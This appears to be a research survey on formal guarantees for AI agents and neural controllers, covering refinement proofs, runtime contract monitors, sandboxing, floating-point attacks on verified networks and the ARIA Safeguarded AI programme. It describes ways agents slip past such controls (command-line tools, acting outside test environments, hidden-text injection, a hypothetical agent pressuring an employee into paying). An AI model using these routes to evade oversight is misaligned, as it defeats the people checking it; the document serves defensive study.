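The proof compares an abstract model of what the policy allows with a model of the framework's actual loop. In both, an action a takes the system from state s to state s′ and produces an event e, such as reading a file. If the system rejects the action, the event has no effect. Each model must include a response to every action in every state, so the system can't satisfy the policy by getting stuck.

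A policy is a condition P(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. Write s₁, e₁ and P₁ for the abstract system and s₂, e₂ and P₂ for the framework. The framework refines the abstract system if there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events such that:

1. R links the two starting states.
2. If R links s₁ and s₂, and action a can take the framework from s₂ to s₂′ with event e₂, then the same action can take the abstract system from s₁ to some s₁′ with some event e₁. R must link s₁′ and s₂′, and Q must link e₁ and e₂.
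3. For every such pair of steps, P₁(s₁, a, e₁, s₁′) ⇒ P₂(s₂, a, e₂, s₂′).

R is a simulation relation, as in the first section. Q is necessary because only events affect the outside world.

The theorem has two hypotheses. Every step of the abstract system must satisfy P₁ for any sequence of actions, and the framework must refine the abstract system. Then every step of the framework satisfies P₂, whatever model chooses the actions. To prove this, take any model and any run of the framework:

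- By the first two conditions, the abstract system can match the run step by step, with exactly the same actions.
- Every step of the abstract run satisfies P₁, since P₁ holds for all sequences of actions.
- By the third condition, every step of the framework's run satisfies P₂.

A more capable model may find a cleverer sequence of actions, but the first hypothesis already covers all sequences.

Under PocketFlow's policy, the framework may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take at most a fixed number of steps. The interface has four kinds of action, and the proof consists of six Dafny modules. Language models wrote the specification and the proof from the framework's source code, in four runs on two example agents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check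 each path between steps. Moon and Varshney say the next test is whether the method still works for interfaces with dozens of kinds of action.

### A refund agent with a spending limit

Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to $100 in total. The model can return the action Refund(x) for any whole number x. The abstract system records the total r it has paid so far, starting from 0. In response to Refund(x), it may do nothing, or it may pay x if

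0 < x ≤ 100 − r,

after which r′ = r + x. The total therefore never exceeds 100.

The framework instead stores the remaining balance b, which starts at 100. If 0 < x ≤ b, it pays x and sets b′ = b − x. Otherwise it rejects the request. R links r and b when r = 100 − b, and Q links payments of the same amount.

The starting states satisfy R because 0 = 100 − 100. If the framework pays x, then x ≤ b = 100 − r, so the abstract system may pay x too. The new states satisfy R because 100 − b′ = 100 − b + x = r + x. If the framework rejects the request, neither state changes. The framework's policy, that every payment is positive and at most b, follows from the abstract policy by replacing 100 − r with b.

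| Request | Balance before | Response | Balance after | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $100 | pay | $40 | $60 |
| $50 | $40 | reject | $40 | $60 |
| −$30 | $40 | reject | $40 | $60 |
| $40 | $40 | pay | $0 | $100 |

If the programmer had compared each request with 100 instead of b, the proof would fail, because the framework would pay the $50 and the abstract system could not. The third row shows why the proof has to cover every value of the type. Without the check that x is positive, a request for −$30 would raise the balance to $70, although no money had come in. A model trained on ordinary customer conversations might never make such a request, so testing could easily miss the mistake.

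The shop can lose at most $100 to this agent, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. But the agent might still pay the full $100 to the wrong customer.

### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem is about events in the framework. To apply it to the shop's bank account, Moon and Varshney need an assumption they call *effect exclusivity*. Every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the typed interface and correspond to an event in the model.

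Suppose the refund agent can also run commands on a computer that stores the password for the payment service. It could then pay out any amount without sending the framework a refund request. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't protect the shop. AI agents acted outside their intended test environments several times in 2026, so developers have good reason to examine closely the assumption that an agent can issue refunds only through the framework.

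A very general tool can undermine the guarantee even if the agent acts only through the interface. PocketFlow's policy allows any tool on the approved list. If the list includes a command line, the agent can use it to read files outside the chosen folder, and the framework will record only a permitted tool call. The guarantee is then no stronger than the restrictions on the command line. Narrowing the interface strengthens the guarantee but reduces the range of tasks the agent can do.

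Moon and Varshney also recommend running the framework in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on its computer. Engineers usually audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct, and they can miss flaws for years. One flaw in the Linux kernel, disclosed in April 2026, had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

Coding agents need a command line, but it is often impossible to predict a command's effects from its text. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) therefore run each command in an isolated copy of the file system and hold back its network requests. Their software translates the observed effects into typed actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and makes them permanent only if a policy allows them. Because the policy also takes earlier actions into account, it can allow the agent to upload a report but reject the upload if the agent has since copied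 confidential data into the file. Developers can prove in Lean that a policy rules out such leaks in runs of any length.

These proofs rely on the translation from observed effects to actions, which Sistla and colleagues made cautious. If a script reads one file and writes another, the software treats data as having passed from the first to the second, even if none did. As a result, it blocks some harmless commands.

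### Harm through permitted actions

The policy must also be a condition on actions, events and the system's state. The shop could add a database of orders and require that each refund belongs to an order, does not exceed the order's price and happens only once. It could not require that the customer's complaint is true, because nothing in the database shows whether it is. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation for this reason.

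An agent that may send messages can also cause harm without breaking any rule. Suppose the refund agent tells an employee that a customer will sue unless he receives $5,000 today. If the employee believes this and pays, the money leaves through the employee's account, and the agent's balance stays the same. The policy can limit who receives messages and how many the agent sends, but it can't forbid persuasive ones. The shop could restrict the agent to fixed sentences such as "Your refund of $40 is on its way", but then the agent couldn't answer most questions.

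Refusing an action can cause harm. Suppose an agent moves money by withdrawing it from one account and then paying it into another. If the step limit stops the agent between the two actions, the agent has obeyed the policy but the money hasn't arrived. A developer could prevent this by giving the agent a single action for the whole transfer.

### Rules about sequences of tool calls

The spending limit depends on earlier refunds, so the framework has to store the balance. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a general way to write such rules. Its system, ContrAgent, treats the agent as the component in assume-guarantee contracts. The assumption covers the agent's surroundings, such as the permissions it has received, and the guarantee covers its sequence of tool calls.

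ContrAgent turns each contract into *finite automata*, small machines that change state with every call. In the paper's example, the agent needs approval before it pays a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The automaton starts in a state where any refund is a violation. An approval takes it to a second state, where only refunds above $42 are violations. If the agent then requests a $50 refund, the monitor blocks the call before the payment tool runs and sends the reason to the model, which can try something else.

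A monitor that looks at each call separately can't enforce rules like these:

- The agent may pay a refund only after it has checked the refund policy.
- It may not change a customer's file after a money-laundering check.
- It may make at most two transfers.

A third transfer looks just like the first two, and only the count makes it a violation.

A rule that every refund needs a confirmation message at some point, like a requirement that a car eventually arrives, gives the monitor no definite moment to step in. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of missing confirmations at the end of the session, after the refunds have gone out, and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send them. A stricter rule, that the confirmation must be the agent's next action, lets the monitor reject any other action.

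Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. They compared it with an agent without rules, one with the rules in its instructions, and one with a second language model that judged every call:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
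| Rules in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The contracts blocked about as many forbidden tasks as the judge did, but the judge also stopped most of the permitted tasks. On tasks with ten or more rules, the agent with written instructions completed only 18 per cent of what it was allowed to do. With a weaker language model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94 to 45 per cent for the instructions but stayed at 98 per cent for the contracts.

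Xiao and colleagues got a less favourable result in another test, which applied the same contracts to recorded sessions from 23 models. The contracts caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe sessions. The researchers attribute almost all the misses to rules that the contracts didn't contain, which even a perfect monitor could not have enforced.

They also replayed recorded attacks that used text hidden in emails or search results to misdirect an agent. The contracts reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. In 82 per cent of the attacks that the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's written answer, which no rule about tool calls can prevent.

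ContrAgent's monitor has no proof like PocketFlow's, and Xiao and colleagues leave the refinement of contracts to future work. The two approaches should be compatible, because a framework's state can include the state of an automaton. "Pay only if the automaton is in the approved state" is then a condition on a single step, and a proof like PocketFlow's could show that the framework enforces it.

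### When AI writes the proofs

Agent frameworks and most of the tools they call are conventional code. Proofs about such code have always been possible in principle, but few projects had the resources for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which is work that used to take experts years.

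The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains how the project turned these tests into specifications. The developers compile each test program with extra checks, so that an invalid memory access causes a crash instead of going unnoticed. Claude then writes a proof that no input crashes the program, and the core of the theorem prover Rocq checks it, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The inputs play the same role as the actions in the PocketFlow proof, since the program must handle all of them.

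The project covered 239 test programs and found hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz tests are unlikely to include. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. At either length, no human team could have written them by hand at a reasonable cost.

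The proofs only rule out crashes, so an image library could pass and still return the wrong picture. They also cover only the way each test program calls its library, and another program might call the same functions in a different order and crash. *Pre-QED* introduces test programs that represent every legal use of a library and offers them for 29 libraries as open challenges.

AI has also found bugs in a framework that developers use for real agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe in *The proof is in the spec* how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, mostly in Lean. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They call the result good news but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, they argue, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification and model.

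In the PocketFlow project, Moon and Varshney worried that an AI with access to the code would write a specification that merely described that code, and any program satisfies a description of itself. They therefore had the AI derive the safety requirement without seeing the code, and compared the result with one derived with access to the code.

One example agent answers questions by reading documents from an approved list. The template for safety requirements had no place for documents, only a record of tool calls and a list of approved tools. Without the code, the AI treated reading a document as a tool call, so the requirement still restricted which documents the agent could read. With the code, it distinguished documents from tools and left the record of tool calls empty. The requirement that every recorded call be on the approved list was then met because there were no recorded calls.

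Dafny accepted both proofs. Both had also passed a check for empty specifications and another that inserted a deliberate error to see whether the proof would fail. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety requirement applies to something in at least one reachable state. A requirement about a record that stays empty in every run would fail this check.

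## What do the proofs take for granted?

Dafny accepted a safety proof about a record that was always empty, because no proof checker can determine whether a requirement is the one its author needed. The other guarantees also have a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't establish. For a car with a neural controller, this includes the computer's arithmetic, the sensors, the clock, the brakes and the formula that defines safety.

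### Rounding

VerSAILLE's theorem treats a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits, so near one million the available numbers are 1/16 apart. A program that adds 1,000,000 to 0.66 and then subtracts 1,000,000 gets 0.6875, the same result it gets if it starts with 0.7.

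Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a verified result. They dimmed a picture until a verifier could only just confirm that no small change would alter the network's answer. Then they took the changed picture that came closest to altering the answer and varied its pixels by less than a millionth until rounding errors made the network give a different answer. Each implementation of the network rounded differently, so each needed its own search.

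A more cautious verifier might leave enough slack to absorb these errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated this with a program that certifies image classifiers. Let m be the gap between the network's highest score and the score of another class. If a change of size ε to the picture can shrink this gap by at most Lε, the answer can't switch to that class as long as

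m > Lε.

The program is itself formally verified and computes with exact fractions, so only the network's rounding could make its certificates wrong. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only when ε was about two millionths or less. At the usual values, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found none.

Murray then altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it adds a million to certain intermediate values and cancels the addition later. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network still labelled 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 before. The program certified 9,549 images, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a similarly altered network on another set of images, at least 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. Rounding is therefore a minor problem for developers who train their own networks,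 but a serious one for a company that accepts a supplier's network because it comes with a certificate.

To account for rounding, Murray requires m > Lε + D, where D bounds the effect of rounding on all pictures within ε. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

The bound also has to hold on the machine that runs the network. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0 and (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1, so the order of additions matters. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks whose outputs depend on such differences. On the same graphics chip, one of these networks labelled 98.11 per cent of images correctly when it processed ten at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed them one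 at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected all the manipulated networks.

### From a proof to fixed-point code

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE to networks that round their calculations. The method uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point, so each rounding error has a known limit.

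The first is to check whether the envelope can tolerate errors at all. Teuber and colleagues treat this as a game in which the controller picks an action from the envelope and an opponent then adds an error of at most δ. The envelope is *robust* if the controller can keep the system safe forever. The controller loses this game if its robot can drive towards a wall or stand still but can't reverse. If the robot is 10 centimetres from the wall and its speed can be off by 0.25 metres per second, it may hit the wall within a second even when told to stand still. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because small errors can keep pushing the robot forwards, but the controller can keep it safe if it can also reverse.

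The second step is to verify the network g with the error included. For the robot, the verifier has to show that

p ≥ 0 ∧ −δ ≤ e ≤ δ ⇒ p + T(g(p) + e) ≥ 0.

This builds in the margin Tδ that also protected the imitation controllers in an earlier section. Finally, a program called Daisy assigns each number enough bits to keep the total rounding error below δ. For a simple robot controller with δ = 0.25, 17 bits were enough, and the calculation took 30 machine cycles, compared with 68 for a 32-bit version.

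The first step exposed a flaw in the cruise-control envelope from the section on VerSAILLE. The envelope let the car wait until only full braking could prevent a crash, which is safe only if the brakes deliver their full force. With braking at 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres. If an error reduces the braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres, so a car that starts braking at 40 metres hits the car in front at a relative speed of almost 9 m/s. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved the new one safe and robust, and verified the original network against it with errors of up to 1.

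Networks that choose from a short list of actions need a slightly different argument. At the border between "brake" and "hold speed", the smallest rounding error can change the choice. The verifier must therefore show that wherever an error could change the choice, the new action is also safe. The two aircraft networks that passed in exact arithmetic also passed this test.

| Network | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Code generation |
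|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1 min | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" in force | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" in force | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h |

The result still depends on the verifier, Daisy and the hardware compiler, any of which could contain a bug. Fink and colleagues note that checking the final code can reveal errors introduced by such translation steps that a proof about the design would miss, but in their experience, general-purpose code-checking tools can't handle large networks.

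### Late and wrong readings

The same method can allow for sensor errors, but only up to a limit that someone has to choose. The simple robot controller picks a new speed every second. At distance p, it drives towards the wall at

9.5 − 100/(p + 10),

where a negative result means that it reverses. Teuber and colleagues proved it safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the distance reading and the speed. In metres and seconds, the worst case at the wall is a reading of 0.25 metres. The robot then tries to reverse at 0.256 metres per second, and the speed error leaves 0.006, so it still moves away. If the reading is 0.3 metres, the robot tries to reverse at only 0.209, and the same speed error pushes it 4 centimetres into the wall.

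A late decision can have the same effect. With both errors at their limit, a robot 30 centimetres from the wall drives towards it at 0.271 metres per second. After one second it is still 3 centimetres away. If the next decision comes after 1.2 seconds, the robot hits the wall, even though every reading was within the permitted error. Similarly, the drone in the SOTER experiments crashed 34 times because its computer ran a correct fallback too late.

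In Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues' *Case Study* (2019), a wrong assumption about a sensor undermined proofs about a real vehicle. A small racing car had to drive round a corner in a hallway using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner. The researchers trained twelve networks with two methods, DDPG and TD3. A verifier proved for seven of them that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds. The verifier crashed or ran out of time on the other five. All twelve networks then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed.

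| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 verified, DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 verified, TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 4 unverified, DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 unverified, TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The proofs assumed that every laser ray returns the distance to the wall it hits. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports open space. Ivanov and colleagues also simulated four of the networks with five random rays missing near the corner. The two DDPG networks crashed often and the two TD3 networks less so, much as in the real hallway. With the shiny surfaces exposed, a network's training method was a much better predictor of its safety than whether it had been verified, and the two verified DDPG networks did worse than the unverified ones. The samples are small, but ten crashes in ten runs with a verified network are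 hard to attribute to chance.

The car's timing was also tight. Readings arrive ten times a second, and at its top speed of about 2.4 metres per second the car travels 24 centimetres between them. If it is heading straight for a wall, a delay of an eighth of a second uses up the whole 30-centimetre margin.

### Proving the wrong requirement

Even with perfect sensors, a proof shows only that a system matches its written requirements. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, helps engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of using FRET in four projects.

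One requirement for an inspection rover is "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". If an engineer leaves out the word "always", FRET defaults to "eventually", and a rover that starts with a full battery and runs flat an hour later satisfies the requirement. The omission turns a safety property into a progress property, and a theorem prover would accept a proof of either.

Another project concerned a robot that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. One requirement was that the robot's position must never equal the target's. If "position" means the centre of each object, the two could collide without violating the requirement. Farrell and colleagues turned such requirements into monitors and ran them in simulation and on a physical test bed, which revealed errors in the requirements themselves.

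Requirements can also be missing. For an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English. Conversations with its engineers and a review of 20 test cases added 28 more detailed ones, for a total of 42. For a hospital ventilator, the researchers could express only 121 of 142 requirements in FRET's language, so any proof based on it leaves out the other 21.

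FRET records which detailed requirement belongs to which general one, but it doesn't check that the detailed ones are enough to ensure the general one. Event-B can check this when the relationship is a refinement. Farrell and colleagues translated some of the ventilator's requirements into Event-B by hand and found that several pairs were refinements, while others weren't. Event-B has no built-in notion of time, so they added a clock to the model. The proof assumes that the real ventilator's clock agrees with the model's.

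### After retraining

A proof about a network's weights covers only those weights. According to the table above, producing a new proof and new code takes about 1.7 hours for the cruise-control network and about 2.2 hours for the "do not climb" network. That delay is acceptable if a company updates its cars once a month, but not if the network keeps learning while the car drives. The new network may also fail the proof, in which case the developer has to train it again.

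The theorem about the envelope still holds after retraining. A monitor like VeriPhy, which Teuber and colleagues describe as providing guarantees "around, not of, the controller itself", also remains valid.

But retraining can change more than the weights. In the first section, a car 10 metres from the wall could safely pick a velocity of −15 metres per second, because it would choose again after half a second, 2.5 metres from the wall. Suppose the developers install a larger network that needs 0.7 seconds for each decision. If the monitor still checks 10 − 0.5 × 15, it will approve the action, and the car will hit the wall before the next decision. A new network that outputs speeds in kilometres per hour would cause similar trouble, and so would worn brakes, even if nobody changed the software.

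Someone also has to keep track of which proof belongs to which system. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that a regulator or customer who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system they are dealing with. A certificate that identifies the exact weights, the software version and the assumed reaction time would at least reveal a mismatch.

### Guaranteed safe AI

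Some researchers want to extend guarantees of this kind to AI systems far more capable than a cruise control. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose doing this with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

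For the car in the first section, the world model is p′ = p + Tv and the specification is p > 0. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would include power stations, weather and demand, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. The AI would propose a control program with a proof, and a *gatekeeper* would let the program run only if the proof passed.

The main argument for this approach is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A very capable AI might find a control program that no engineer could understand, but a small, simple program could still check its proof. People wouldn't have to trust the AI's intentions or predict its behaviour from tests. As AI gets better at proving theorems, this approach gets more powerful, while testing gets harder because the AI can do more things that nobody thought to test.

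Sceptics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require models and measurements far beyond what is available. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the chemistry of the human body, and proving that an AI adviser won't manipulate a government would require a model of how people respond to arguments.

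A simple calculation shows how much depends on the model. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a disaster to one in a million, provided that the model is right, and experts are 99 per cent sure that it is. The overall bound is then

0.01 + 0.000001,

or just over 1 per cent. Improving the proof to one in a billion would make almost no difference. A capable AI may also make the model's errors more dangerous. If it searches through millions of plans for one that looks both safe and profitable in the model, it may well find a plan that only looks safe because the model is wrong.

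One reply is that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. The highway theorem allows for the car ahead braking at any moment, so it doesn't need to predict when that will happen. Ammann wants models that can express this kind of uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities. This approach works if the possibilities are few enough that some useful action is safe in all of them. A model that allowed people to respond to advice in any way would be correct, but hardly any advice would be provably safe.

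Another reply is to compare the model with reality while the system runs. If the observations don't fit the model, a backup controller takes over. This is the Simplex architecture again, and it works only if there is some warning before the harm occurs. A grid operator may notice unexpected voltages in time to disconnect a line, but someone who releases a dangerous molecule gets no such warning.

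Developers could also limit the approach to areas with good models. Software is the most promising area, because a program's behaviour follows from the rules of its language and the chip that runs it. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified software held up against sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. For scientific subjects such as epidemics and the economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The sceptics seem to be right on this point, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the epidemic.

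### ARIA's change of course

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. As Ammann explains, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

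That plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. ARIA had intended to fund a team to train specialised AI for the programme, but he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills. ARIA cancelled the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed and moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

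ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. It is instead spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure, according to its current *Safeguarded AI* page. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices, as well as systems that contain AI agents. Earlier projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue until their scheduled end. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

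The move towards software fits the sceptics' argument, but ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better cybersecurity, not the difficulty of modelling the world. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to arrive in time. Even a perfect gatekeeper offers little protection against an AI whose developer doesn't use it.

In the new plan, AI agents will not only find proofs but also help people write the world models and specifications, and a proof checker can't detect mistakes in those. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in these documents as proofs become easier to produce. Part of the programme is developing ways for people to audit them, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. She lists as an open question whether it is reasonable to assume that the most advanced models will remain steerable through 2030.
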